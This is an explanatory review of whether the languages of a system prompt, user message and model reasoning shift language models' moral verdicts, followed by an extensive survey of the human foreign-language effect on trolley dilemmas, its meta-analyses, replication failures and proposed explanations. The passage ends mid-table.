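# How the Language of Instructions and of Conversation Shapes a Model's Moral Choices

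## The languages in a conversation and the dilemmas used as tests

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by continuing the text it receives. People mostly use these models as chat assistants, and some of their questions are moral, such as whether they treated a sister fairly or whether a parent's demand is reasonable. The same assistant can answer these questions in English, Arabic or Chinese, and researchers have begun to test whether the language changes its moral judgments.

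Suppose a company offers an assistant for family advice. Its developers write the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before anything the customer types, in English. It tells the model to be polite, keep to family matters and give no legal advice. A customer then writes in Arabic that her brother borrowed money from their mother and never repaid it. She told the whole family at a wedding, and now he refuses to speak to her. She asks whether she was wrong. The model writes out some reasoning in English or Arabic, then replies in Arabic. Finding out whether the choice of languages changes the verdict takes more than one test, because the language can vary in the system prompt, the customer's message, the reasoning and the reply.

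### One sequence of text

The model receives the separate messages in the customer's chat window as a single string. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that maintains widely used software for running language models, explains the conversion. The software stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and content. The role "system" marks directions on how the model should act, "user" marks what the person writes, and "assistant" marks what the model writes. A template then joins the list into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Many templates insert special tokens where one message stops and the next begins. For many models, the template also adds a marker at the end that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the customer's message.

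The English instructions and the Arabic complaint are therefore in the same sequence, and both can influence every word the model writes after them. So the language of a system prompt could affect a moral verdict even if the instructions have nothing to do with morality.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning joins the sequence too. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that anyone can download, whose format puts reasoning in one "channel" and the answer that the user sees in another. In conversations of several turns, OpenAI tells developers to remove the reasoning from earlier turns. The Arabic messages and answers then accumulate, while any English reasoning is removed once its turn is over.

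That leaves four places where a language can vary:

| Place in the sequence | Who writes it | Language in the example |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company | English |
| User's messages | The customer | Arabic |
| Written reasoning | The model | English or Arabic |
| Answer | The model | Arabic |

The input language is the language of the customer's request, and the reasoning language is the language of the reasoning that the model visibly writes out. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, a study of moral verdicts in English and Chinese, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) control the language of the written reasoning and make no claims about the computation inside the model.

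Different people control different rows of the table, and they may know little about each other's choices. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how it wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes operators from users. Operators are the businesses and developers who typically write the system prompt, while users write in the conversation. Anthropic wants Claude to assume, unless the context suggests otherwise, that the user may be unable to see the operator's instructions. The customer with the unpaid loan may therefore not know that part of her conversation is in English.

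Companies also rank the roles so that a model can settle conflicts between instructions. In the gpt-oss format, system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* uses "Chain of Command" as the name for the company's general framework for deciding which instructions apply. Such a ranking does not determine how the language of an instruction should affect a model's judgment, since writing a prompt in English is not an instruction to judge family quarrels as English speakers would.

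### Writing in a language and asking for one

The language an instruction is written in is easy to confuse with the language it asks for. "Reply in Arabic," for example, is an English sentence that calls for Arabic. In an example from Anthropic, an operator's system prompt tells the model to "respond only in formal English" and avoid casual language, but the user writes in French. The operator may have wanted English whatever the user's language, or may have wanted formality and never thought about French speakers. If nothing else in the prompt helps, Anthropic suggests that Claude might answer formally in both languages.

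Experiments often vary one of these and hold the other constant. Li and colleagues vary the language that the instruction asks for. To get Chinese reasoning, they tell the model in English, "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese." The wording of the task stays the same in every condition, so the model still has English instructions even when they pair a Chinese dilemma with Chinese reasoning. Translating the entire prompt changes the language of the instructions along with that of the dilemma, and leaves the model free to reason in whatever language its training favours. If the two experiments get different results, they may not contradict each other, because they varied different languages.

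The sentence about the native Chinese speaker asks for a language but also gives the model an identity, so a model might change its verdict because it is playing a Chinese person rather than because it is writing Chinese. Li and colleagues list this among the possible explanations of their results. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compares four strategies for introducing a language into a prompt, each against an English baseline, on questions that call for interpersonal advice. A model told to reason in Arabic may keep reasoning in English, so an experimenter has to read the reasoning, or have software check it, before counting the trial as Arabic.

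The system prompt has been studied less than the other places. Zhang, Zhou and Ergen (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability*, observe that earlier work on system prompts used only English settings, although a company with customers in many countries would benefit from a single prompt that works reliably in all their languages. The company in the example is in this position, with one English prompt and no particular reason to translate it.

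### Matched and mismatched conditions

Each experimental condition assigns a language to each slot. Li and colleagues use two slots and write each condition as a pair, with the input language first and the reasoning language second. English and Arabic give four pairs, two matched (English-English and Arabic-Arabic) and two mismatched (English-Arabic and Arabic-English). Three languages give nine pairs. Adding the system prompt as a third slot turns the four English and Arabic conditions into eight, only two of which use the same language throughout.

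Many tests use only matched conditions, which is reasonable because a user who writes in Arabic generally wants everything in Arabic. But comparing all-English with all-Arabic conditions changes the language of both the dilemma and the reasoning, so if the verdicts differ, an experimenter can't tell which change was responsible. Mismatched conditions let the experimenter separate the two effects by changing one language at a time.

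Tests that mix languages can lead an experimenter to mistake the effect of one language for the effect of a mismatch. Suppose a model is more forgiving whenever it reasons in Arabic, whatever the language of the dilemma. If an experimenter gives it an English dilemma and switches its reasoning from English to Arabic, its verdicts soften, and the experimenter may wrongly attribute the change to the mismatch between the two languages. With an Arabic dilemma, the same switch softens the verdicts by as much even though it removes a mismatch, which shows that the softening comes from reasoning in Arabic.

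A mismatch effect is a change in decisions that comes from two slots differing in language, beyond what each language does by itself. One way to look for it is to compare the average verdict in the two mismatched conditions with the average in the two matched ones. Within each pair of conditions, English and Arabic each fill the input slot once and the reasoning slot once, so any steady influence of one language in one slot affects both averages equally and cancels out of the comparison. If the remaining difference is too large to be chance, the combination of languages itself matters, which statisticians call an interaction. The clearest case would be a model that is harsher in both mismatched conditions than in either matched one.

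Even then, the result would apply only to English and Arabic. To claim that mixing languages in itself changes a model's decisions, an experimenter would need to find the same pattern in several language pairs, preferably including some without English. This claim is independent of the claim that a particular language shifts verdicts.

### Trolleys

Much of the research uses a few thought experiments that philosophers devised for another purpose. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram whose only choice is which of two narrow tracks to take. The first has five workmen on it and the second has a single workman. Foot thought it obvious that the driver should steer towards the one, and asked why it is not equally obvious that a judge may have an innocent man executed to stop a mob from killing five hostages. She answered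 that the driver must injure either five people or one, so he should do the lesser injury. The judge would injure one person to aid others, and she argued that the duty to give aid is generally weaker than the duty not to injure.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, challenged this answer by moving the decision from the driver to a passer-by. In what is now called the switch dilemma, the passer-by can throw a switch that diverts the trolley from five people to one. If he does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody. Foot's principle would therefore forbid him to throw the switch, but Thomson held that he may. She then imagined a second bystander on a footbridge above the track, who could stop the trolley by giving a very heavy man a small shove into its path. Everyone she had asked about this footbridge dilemma said that the shove would be wrong, although the numbers are the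 same. Thomson argued that both bystanders turn a threat to five into a threat to one, but that pushing a man off a bridge is itself an infringement of his rights, whereas turning a trolley onto another track is not.

The pair appeals to psychologists because the death toll is the same in both dilemmas, yet most people react to them differently. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) sets out the usual terms. A utilitarian choice is the one with the best total outcome, so throwing the switch and pushing the man both count. A deontological choice follows a moral rule, here the rule against killing, whatever the outcome. Researchers also call a dilemma personal if the harm comes from direct physical force, as on the footbridge, and impersonal if it comes about indirectly, as with the switch. This does not always match the moral distinction philosophers want to make. Thomson considered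 a version in which the bystander wobbles the handrail to make the man fall without touching him, and thought it no better than pushing him.

The labels "utilitarian" and "deontological" describe an answer, not the motive behind it. Gawronski and Ng point out that a person may agree to push the man off the footbridge because the five lives weigh heavily with them or because killing him troubles them little. A person may also refuse either because they follow a rule about protecting people from harm or because they dislike intervening. To distinguish these two motives, Gawronski and Ng describe a variant in which the man is already falling and a bystander could save him by grabbing his arm, at the cost of the five. The rule-follower should now act, while the person who dislikes intervening will still do nothing. Likewise, if a model accepts more sacrifices in Arabic than in English, we can't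 tell from the count whether the change is in the weight given to the five lives, the weight given to the rule against harm, or the tendency not to intervene.

### Verdicts on everyday conflicts

Some studies of models use everyday conflicts instead of trolley problems, which few people will ever face. A popular source is "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict they were part of and other members judge whether they behaved badly. In one case from Li and colleagues, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she first takes a paternity test. The model reads the story and assigns blame.

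The set of permitted answers matters. One of the prompts in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) offers five labels: the writer is at fault, the other party is at fault, both are, neither is, or there is too little information to tell. Li and colleagues allow only two, at fault or not at fault. A model that would otherwise blame both parties must choose one of these, and in such a case a slight influence could be enough to change the verdict.

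Blame verdicts also measure something different from trolley choices. The model judges something that has already happened, nobody has to die, and usually no option is the utilitarian one. The language can change how harshly the model judges. If a model is more lenient towards the people in these stories when it reasons in Chinese, language has affected its verdicts, but this doesn't show that it would push the man off the footbridge.

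### Why the question came up

The idea of testing models this way came partly from research on the foreign-language effect in people's moral judgments. In experiments, people who read a moral dilemma in a foreign language have more often accepted sacrificing one person to save several than those who read it in their native language.

*Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024) starts from an earlier test of moral reasoning that was in English only, although many of the models tested could handle other languages. If the language of a dilemma can alter a person's judgment, a model's English score may be a poor guide to the answers it gives an Arabic speaker. *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (2024) also draws on research on this effect in people as background for tests in several languages.

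The foreign-language effect in people is only a loose analogy for a mismatch between the language of a model's system prompt and the language of the conversation. In the first experiment of *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) used one language for the consent form, the dilemma and the conversation with the experimenter, so even participants tested in a foreign language faced no mismatch within the session. A model has no mother tongue, so no language is foreign to it in the same sense. The nearest equivalent is perhaps a language that is scarce in its training text, but such a language can still match the system prompt.

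## The foreign-language effect in people and how well it replicates

Costa and colleagues predicted that more people would accept sacrificing one person to save several if they read the dilemma in a foreign language instead of their native one. People tend to react less strongly to emotional phrases in a foreign language, and a weaker reaction might make the sacrifice easier to accept. But there was also reason to expect the opposite, because reading a foreign language takes effort, and earlier experiments had found that mental load and stress make people less willing to accept such a sacrifice.

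### The original experiments

Their first experiment used the footbridge dilemma, with a cartoon of the scene. The 317 participants belonged to four groups, each with its own pair of languages. The researchers randomly assigned people within each group to their native or foreign language. On average, the participants were about 21 years old, had started learning the foreign language at about 14, and rated their reading of it at 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 5.

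| Native language | Foreign language | People | Would push the man, native | Would push the man, foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Spanish | 112 | 28% | 44% |
| English | French | 107 | 20% | 33% |
| Korean | English | 80 | 0% | 7.5% |
| Spanish or English | Hebrew | 18 | 10% | 75% |
| All groups | | 317 | 20% | 33% |

In all four groups, more people would push the man when they read the dilemma in the foreign language. The Hebrew group had only 18 people, and Costa and colleagues attributed its gap of 65 percentage points to this small size. Without that group, 21% overall would push the man in their native language and 31% in the foreign one, a difference still larger than chance would usually produce.

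The researchers left out 72 other people, 41 of them because they had not understood the scenario. Only the foreign-language packet contained a comprehension check, so most of these exclusions were probably from the foreign-language group. Removing people from one group after random assignment can make the two groups differ in ways unrelated to the language they read.

The second, larger experiment tested two other explanations. Of its 725 participants, 397 were native Spanish speakers with English as a foreign language and 328 were native English speakers with Spanish as a foreign language. Each answered both the footbridge and the switch dilemmas. In the footbridge dilemma, 18% said they would push the man when asked in their native language, compared with 44% in the foreign one. In the switch dilemma, 81% said they would divert the trolley when asked in their native language and 80% in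 the foreign one.

It is unlikely that the foreign-language readers were too confused to follow the story and guessed. Random answers pull any percentage towards 50%, so guessing could have raised the footbridge figure. To raise it from 18% to 44%, though, about four in five foreign-language readers would have had to guess. That much guessing would also have lowered the switch figure from 81% to about 56%, but it hardly changed. Some participants also took a short test of logical reasoning, and 60% of those who took it in the foreign language solved at least one of its three problems, compared with 47% in the native language.

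The other explanation was that Spanish might bring to mind a more collectivist culture and so make people more willing to sacrifice one person for the group. If so, native Spanish speakers should also have been more willing to push the man when reading in Spanish, but only 19% would do so in Spanish, compared with 47% in English. Among native English speakers, 18% would push him in English and 40% in Spanish. Both groups were more willing to push him in their foreign language, so the result can't be an effect of Spanish or English by itself.

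The students in this experiment took part in classrooms of 10 to 50, and everyone in a room used the same language. Students in one room may share a subject, a teacher or a mood, so 725 students in a few dozen rooms provide less evidence than 725 people assigned individually. The statistical test treated them as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it was. The 26-point gap is also twice the 13-point gap in the first experiment, which assigned people individually.

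### Variations on the footbridge

*Our Moral Choices Are Foreign to Us* (Corey, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2017) reports nine further experiments with about 2,000 students at Spanish universities. Five of the seven researchers had worked on the original study, so this was not an independent replication. The students were native Spanish speakers who had learned English later, and each answered one dilemma resembling the footbridge and one resembling the switch. One experiment had two versions, so there are ten comparisons for each type of dilemma.

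| Footbridge-like dilemma | Accepted sacrifice, native | Accepted sacrifice, foreign | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard footbridge | 19% | 43% | Yes |
| Shoot one hostage so that terrorists spare five | 39% | 54% | Yes |
| Footbridge, after a switch dilemma in the other language | 29% | 47% | Yes |
| The five on the track are Spanish | 15% | 27% | Yes |
| The five on the track are American | 19% | 36% | Yes |
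| A button drops the man onto the track | 55% | 67% | No |
| "Would you let five people die?" | 41% | 60% | Yes |
| "Would you let five people die by not pushing him?" | 38% | 41% | No |
| The man is disabled for life, not killed | 24% | 40% | Yes |
| The man is seriously injured, not killed | 36% | 43% | No |

The foreign-language figure is higher in every row, and in seven of the ten the difference is statistically reliable, meaning that chance alone would produce one as large less than 5% of the time. Ten other dilemmas were switch-like, such as one where pressing a button diverts smoke from a hospital room with five patients to a room with one. Only one of these ten showed a reliable difference, with 74% willing to divert a trolley in Spanish and 87% in English, and Corey and colleagues suspect that result was a fluke.

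The three footbridge-like comparisons without a reliable difference may reflect sample size rather than real limits of the effect. Each experiment had about 100 people per language. If the true shares were 32% and 46%, close to the averages across these experiments, a comparison of that size would show a reliable difference only a little more than half the time. Seven reliable differences in ten comparisons is therefore about what a steady, moderate effect would produce.

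There is better evidence that the severity of the harm matters. When the harm to the man was reduced from death to disability to injury, acceptance of pushing him rose from 19% to 24% to 36% in the native language. In the foreign language it was 43%, 40% and 43%. The gap narrowed because native-language readers were more willing to push when the harm was less severe. A direct test of whether the gap depended on severity was statistically significant, but only barely.

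The experiment in the third row of the table comes closest to testing a mismatch between the language of the instructions and that of the dilemma. Corey and colleagues wanted to know whether the effect comes from changing languages, since people who spend the day in Spanish must change to read a dilemma in English. They gave everyone instructions in Spanish. Half then read the switch dilemma in Spanish and the footbridge dilemma in English, and the other half did the reverse. Although everyone had to change languages, the gap on the footbridge dilemma was still 18 points, compared with 24 when each person used a single language throughout, a difference well within chance. So Spanish instructions before an English dilemma did not noticeably strengthen or weaken the effect. However, no group had English instructions and a Spanish dilemma, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a mismatch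 with the instructions.

### Putting the results on one scale

Corey and colleagues combined their ten footbridge-like comparisons into a risk ratio of 1.44, with a plausible range of 1.26 to 1.64, so people were 1.44 times as likely to accept the sacrifice in a foreign language as in their native one. For the switch-like dilemmas, the ratio was 1.03, with a range that included no effect.

Other researchers report odds ratios or Hedges' g. An odds ratio compares odds instead of percentages. If 20% of people accept a sacrifice, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 2 would double the odds to 0.5, which corresponds to 33%. Hedges' g, usually written as g, expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

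To turn g into percentages, statisticians imagine that each person has some degree of willingness to accept the sacrifice and says yes if it passes a threshold. If willingness follows a bell-like curve called the logistic distribution, then

odds ratio = e^(g × π/√3) ≈ e^(1.81 × g).

If g = 0.32, the exponent is 1.81 × 0.32 = 0.58, so the odds ratio is about 1.79. If 20% of people accept the sacrifice in their native language, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 1.79 = 0.447 in the foreign language. Those odds correspond to 0.447 / 1.447 = 0.309, or about 31% acceptance. The same g would move 50% to about 64% and 80% to about 88%. The gap in percentage points therefore depends partly on the native-language acceptance rate, which varies with the dilemma and the group.

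### Four meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Four appeared in 2021 and 2022: *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi, Gatti and colleagues, 2021), *Decision-making depends on language* (Del Maschio, Crespi and colleagues, 2022), *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022), and *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022). All four found an effect, but they differ on its size and on its moderators, the factors that make it larger or smaller.

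| Meta-analysis | What it combines | Size of effect | 20% in the native language becomes | Factors tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circi and colleagues | Decisions, including moral ones | Small to moderate | | Similarity of the two languages mattered; proficiency did not |
| Del Maschio and colleagues | Moral dilemmas and choices about risk | Odds ratio 1.34 | 25% | None of the five tested mattered reliably |
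| Stankovic and colleagues | Yes-or-no answers to moral dilemmas | Small to moderate, in personal dilemmas | | Weaker in people who rated their reading higher |
| Zhu and colleagues | Moral dilemmas and everyday moral judgments | g = 0.23 overall, 0.32 in personal dilemmas | 28% overall, 31% in personal dilemmas | Type of story mattered; gender and language family did not |

Much of the disagreement about size comes from what each team counted. About a fifth of Del Maschio and colleagues' comparisons were not moral dilemmas. Many of those asked people to choose between two medicines, a problem in which choices depend on whether the text describes lives saved or lives lost. The moral dilemmas were a mix of footbridge-like and switch-like ones. Including comparisons in which language makes little difference lowers the average, which is also why Zhu and colleagues' overall figure is lower than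 their figure for personal dilemmas. Corey and colleagues' risk ratio of 1.44 applies only to footbridge-like dilemmas. At the 32% acceptance they found in the native language, it is equivalent to a g of about 0.33, almost the same as Zhu and colleagues' estimate for personal dilemmas.

Del Maschio and colleagues compared personal with impersonal dilemmas and found no reliable difference, but their comparison was imprecise. If the true gap were as large as the one between Zhu and colleagues' estimates for the two types, they would have found a reliable difference only about half the time, so the two teams' results are compatible.

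Zhu and colleagues report in their abstract that there is no effect in impersonal dilemmas, but their table gives g = 0.11, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.20, which excludes zero. The estimate was 0.27 in studies where people answered on a graded scale, but only 0.05, which could easily be zero, in studies that asked for a yes or a no. This may be because a scale can detect shifts in willingness that are too small to change a yes-or-no answer. The studies with scales may also have differed in other ways, since they supplied only eight of the 33 effects.

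For everyday moral judgments, in which people evaluate someone's conduct, the estimated effect was 0.12, and the range included zero. The two largest samples in this category, with 708 and 667 people, gave effects of 0.04 and 0.01. The evidence that a foreign language changes these judgments is weak. These tasks are closer than the footbridge dilemma to the family quarrels that some researchers now give to language models.

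The published tables also appear to contain errors. Zhu and colleagues list 18 effects from Corey and colleagues, labeled alternately "impersonal" and "personal". The values fit Corey and colleagues' percentages only if the first nine all belong to switch-like dilemmas and the last nine to footbridge-like ones. For instance, the standard footbridge dilemma is listed at 0.32, which fits the hospital dilemma, while its true value of 0.64 is listed for the version with the button. With the correct labels, the footbridge-like effects average 0.36 and the switch-like ones 0.02, but with the printed labels the averages are nearly equal, at 0.19 and 0.18.

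If the calculation used the printed labels, Zhu and colleagues underestimated the effect in personal dilemmas and overestimated it in impersonal ones. With every effect weighted equally, correcting the labels would raise the personal estimate by about 0.03 and lower the impersonal one by about 0.04. The impersonal estimate would then be close enough to zero to fit the abstract.

Del Maschio and colleagues' table has a similar problem. The columns for accepting and refusing the sacrifice appear to be swapped for Costa and colleagues' experiments, so the table shows every Korean reading in Korean as accepting it, when none did. The data behind the odds ratio of 1.34 may include this mistake, so the ratio is best treated as approximate.

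The studies' results also varied more than chance would explain. Del Maschio and colleagues would expect 95% of similar future studies to find an odds ratio between 0.29 and 6.11 (the prediction interval). If 20% of people accept a sacrifice in their native language, anywhere from 7% to 60% could accept it in a foreign language. The average effect is positive, but a new study could easily find no effect or the opposite effect.

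### Missing studies

Meta-analyses can exaggerate an effect if studies that found no effect stay unpublished. A common check is a funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its precision. Small studies scatter more widely than large ones, but without publication bias they should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. In Del Maschio and colleagues' plot, the least precise studies reported the largest effects, and imprecise studies with no effect or the opposite effect were missing.

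Egger's test, which checks for this kind of lopsidedness, was not significant, and Del Maschio and colleagues concluded there was no evidence of publication bias. They suggest that differences between the studies might explain the shape of the plot. That is possible, but a non-significant test can't rule out missing studies, and they included only articles from peer-reviewed journals, where this bias would arise.

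They also counted each dilemma as a separate experiment. Their total of 13,886 participants counts many people more than once, because in several of the studies the same person answered two or even six dilemmas. One person's answers tend to be correlated, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 13,886 different people.

Zhu and colleagues included three Chinese master's theses as well as journal articles. Two experiments in the theses produced some of the largest effects in the collection, both above g = 1.1, while others found almost no effect.

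### Failures to replicate

Researchers can best protect against selective publication by committing to a plan in advance. In a preregistered study, they record their predictions and planned analysis before they collect data. In a registered report, a journal also agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the result.

Preregistered studies have been less favourable to the effect. Nadarevic and colleagues (2021) ran two and did not consistently find it. Hu and colleagues (2026) found in a registered report that the language made no difference to people's decisions. However, people were less confident in the foreign language, and in the report's first study they reversed their decisions more often. These results suggest that a foreign language can make individual choices less stable without pushing them in one direction. The overall percentages stay the same if as many people change from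 yes to no as from no to yes.

Yavuz and colleagues also found no effect. A study of people who had learned both languages early in life found none either. *Wait, Did I Do That?*, a university thesis, describes experiments with 119 German and 68 Dutch speakers who had learned English later and were highly proficient in it. Each read stories that called for two choices in a row, and the language did not affect the first choice.

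Some of these failures are weak evidence on their own because the studies were small. An experiment needs about 240 people in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 31%. The thesis had 119 and 68 people in total. Čavar and Tytus's earlier study of Croatian speakers who also used German had 30 people per language. By Del Maschio and colleagues' count, five of the 30 would push the man in Croatian and seven of the 30 in German, which is as consistent with no effect as with a rise of 11 points.

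Small studies that do find the effect tend to overstate it, because with few participants only an unusually large difference is statistically reliable. A recent study of 236 women in Barcelona found more acceptance of sacrifice in the foreign language. This suggests that the effect has not disappeared from newer research, but 236 people split between two languages are too few to establish its size, and a sample of women doesn't show whether it is the same in men.

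The preregistered studies that failed to find the effect are harder to set aside, because nobody selected them for their results. They show that giving people a dilemma in a foreign language is not enough to produce the effect dependably. The original findings were not necessarily a fluke, though, because the studies differ in their dilemmas and participants.

### How well people know the language

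Proficiency might explain part of this inconsistency. Costa and colleagues divided the foreign-language readers in their second experiment by how well they said they knew the language. Compared with native-language readers, acceptance of the push was 32 points higher among the less proficient and 20 points higher among the more proficient. They had not planned this comparison, but it has a natural interpretation, since a language is less foreign to people who know it better.

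Corey and colleagues later combined most of their experiments, which gave them enough people to form three groups by proficiency. The least proficient group said they had understood 71% of the text on average, the middle group 94% and the most proficient group all of it.

| Group | Accepted sacrifice, footbridge-like dilemmas | Accepted sacrifice, switch-like dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Native language | 32% | 76% |
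| Foreign language, high proficiency | 43% | 77% |
| Foreign language, middle proficiency | 42% | 78% |
| Foreign language, low proficiency | 52% | 77% |

The effect was about twice as large in the least proficient group as in the middle and high groups, where it was almost the same size, so it did not shrink steadily as proficiency rose. When Corey and colleagues replaced the three groups with people's average self-ratings of reading, writing, speaking and listening, proficiency no longer reliably predicted their answers. Poor comprehension can't account for all of the effect, because even people who reported understanding everything accepted the sacrifice at a rate 11 points higher than native-language readers.

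Self-ratings are a crude measure, since two people with the same ability may rate themselves differently. In their first experiment, Corey and colleagues also had participants translate ten key words and phrases from the dilemmas. Of those with low scores, 56% would push the man, compared with 33% of those with high scores and 19% of the native-language readers. When the researchers divided the same people by self-rating instead, the two halves hardly differed, at 45% and 42%.

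The meta-analyses also differ on proficiency. Stankovic and colleagues found a weaker effect in people who rated their reading higher, while Circi and colleagues and Del Maschio and colleagues found that proficiency made no reliable difference. The last two analyses had only the average proficiency of each sample, which can hide a difference between weaker and stronger readers within a sample. Most samples consisted of people who had learned the language late and knew it moderately well, so the averages were too similar to reveal much. The studies had also measured proficiency on different scales.

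*Bilinguals on the footbridge* (2024), a systematic review of 57 studies, found that proficiency in the foreign language affected answers to personal dilemmas but rarely to impersonal ones. This fits the rest of the evidence, because if a foreign language hardly changes decisions in the switch dilemma, there is little effect for proficiency to strengthen or weaken.

Proficiency is not the whole explanation, though. Dylman and Champoux-Larsson tested several pairs of languages on the footbridge dilemma, and Del Maschio and colleagues list their counts. Among Swedish speakers, 14% would push the man in Swedish and 15% in English, which they knew well. In a comparison with French, which they knew less well, the shares were 13% in Swedish and 31% in French. So far this is what proficiency would predict. But Swedish speakers rated their Norwegian only slightly higher than others rated their French,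 and the shares in Swedish and Norwegian were 18% and 21%, a difference well within chance. Swedish and Norwegian are so close that speakers of one can often follow the other, and perhaps a language has to be unfamiliar in some further sense. (Zhu and colleagues enter the French result with a minus sign, as if fewer people would push the man in French, which contradicts these counts.)

This agrees with Circi and colleagues' finding that the similarity of the two languages matters. Zhu and colleagues found no difference between pairs from the same language family and pairs from different ones, but family is a coarse measure of similarity. It puts the pair English and Spanish in the same category as Swedish and Norwegian, which are much more similar to each other.

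Miozzo and colleagues tested people who had spoken both Italian and a regional language, Venetian or Bergamasque, since childhood. They were fluent in both, and the languages are closely related, so on either account there should have been no effect. Yet they were more willing to push the man when tested in the regional language than in Italian. In Zhu and colleagues' table the effects are 0.29 and 0.37, the second from a sample of 861 people. So the null result in early bilinguals doesn't hold for everyone who learns two languages young.

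*Foreign to whom?* reports a study in which 196 Italian speakers who knew English answered dilemmas in one of the two languages. The researchers measured age of learning, proficiency and the balance between the languages on continuous scales, rather than sorting people into "high" and "low" groups. These factors influenced decisions in English, but only in some dilemmas, and they did not always increase acceptance of sacrifice.

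Whether people hear or read the dilemma may also matter. Brouwer found an effect among proficient Dutch speakers of English who listened to dilemmas but not among those who read them. Del Maschio and colleagues could not confirm this difference across studies because 82% of their comparisons used written text.

### How large an effect to expect

For personal dilemmas, a rise of about ten percentage points is a reasonable summary of the published results. Zhu and colleagues' estimate implies a rise from 20% to 31%. Costa and colleagues' first experiment, excluding the Hebrew group, showed a rise from 21% to 31%, and Corey and colleagues' more proficient readers were 10 or 11 points above the native-language figure. The early 26-point rise in Costa and colleagues' second experiment is well above what later work supports.

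The true average is probably somewhat lower than ten points, because small studies are missing from the funnel plot, the estimate relies on journal articles, and some preregistered studies failed to find the effect. An average of zero seems less likely, because the difference has appeared in several countries, both in English speakers using Spanish and in Spanish speakers using English, and was positive in all ten of Corey and colleagues' footbridge-like comparisons. But the average combines groups with no visible effect, such as Swedes reading English, and groups in which acceptance doubles.

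For the switch and similar dilemmas, any effect on yes-or-no answers is too small to matter for most purposes. The same is true of everyday moral judgments, although fewer studies have tested them. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that people with a moderate command of a foreign language are somewhat more willing, when using it, to accept direct, deliberate harm to one person to save several, but not the broader claim that people become more utilitarian in a foreign language. Most of the evidence for the narrower claim comes from university students answering imaginary dilemmas, and in about two thirds of Del Maschio and colleagues' comparisons the foreign language was English.

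## Why a foreign language might change people's moral choices

Researchers have proposed five main explanations for the foreign-language effect. A foreign language might weaken people's emotions, make them deliberate more, make moral rules harder to recall, make the people in the story seem distant, or leave readers unsure what they have read. Any of these could lead more people to push the man off the footbridge, so researchers have looked for predictions on which the explanations differ.

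### Weaker emotion

Costa and colleagues based their explanation on the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process model of moral judgment. According to this model, the idea of pushing a man to his death provokes a quick emotional aversion, while slower, deliberate thinking favours saving the five. If a foreign language dulls the aversion, people will choose to save the five more often. The switch dilemma provokes less aversion, which would explain why language makes little difference there.

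Foreign words seem to have less emotional force. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), a review chapter, describes experiments that measured skin conductance, which rises when emotional arousal makes people sweat. Words such as "death" and "cancer" produced a weaker response in a language that people had learned formally after the age of seven. But this doesn't show that weaker emotion causes the change in moral choices. If it does, the people whose emotions weaken should also be the ones who become more willing to push.

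Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) tested this link in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*. Their first study replicated the basic finding with 105 Italian students. Approval of pushing the man was 12.8% when students read the dilemma in Italian and 40% when they read it in English or German. In a version of the switch dilemma in which the reader drives the trolley, approval was 54% in Italian and 68% in the foreign languages, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

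In the second study, 152 Chinese students read the dilemmas in Chinese or English and rated how upset, worried and sad each one made them. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average distress was 5.4 in Chinese and 4.9 in English. Distress fell by about the same amount in both dilemmas, but approval rose only in the footbridge dilemma, from 10% in Chinese to 22% in English. In the trolley driver's dilemma, approval was 57% in both languages. The footbridge dilemma was also the less distressing of the two.

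Geipel and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, here distress. The students had also rated on a seven-point scale how permissible the push was, and English raised this rating by 1.41 points. Adjusting for distress reduced the effect only to 1.40 points, so the measured distress explained almost none of it.

This is evidence against the emotion account, but it doesn't refute it. The students rated their distress after giving their verdict, and agreeing to kill someone may itself change how a person feels. The ratings also covered the whole story, including the threat to the five workers, so they might not reflect a weaker aversion to the push itself. *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?* (Kirova, Tang and Conway, 2023) cites a later study that found a role for emotion in highly emotional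 dilemmas. In their native language, participants used more emotionally charged words to justify their decisions and gave more deontological answers.

### Weaker access to moral rules

Geipel and colleagues proposed instead that a foreign language makes social and moral rules harder to bring to mind. People recall memories more easily in the language in which they formed them, and they learn many rules from adults during childhood. In one analysis that Geipel and colleagues cite, 99% of what adults said to children about rules of conduct was about particular actions that were prohibited. Most people have learned a rule against pushing others, but nobody learns a general rule against flipping switches. The account therefore predicts that language will matter whenever an act breaks a familiar rule, even if nobody's life is at stake.

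They arrived at this proposal after their third study, which they designed to test whether the effect is limited to personal dilemmas. About 70 German speakers rated four actions in German or English. Two were the trolley cases. The others were keeping the cash from a wealthy stranger's lost wallet and smothering a crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find a group of hidden villagers. A rating of 1 meant forbidden, and 4 meant permissible.

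| Action | Rating in German | Rating in English | Difference | Reliable? |
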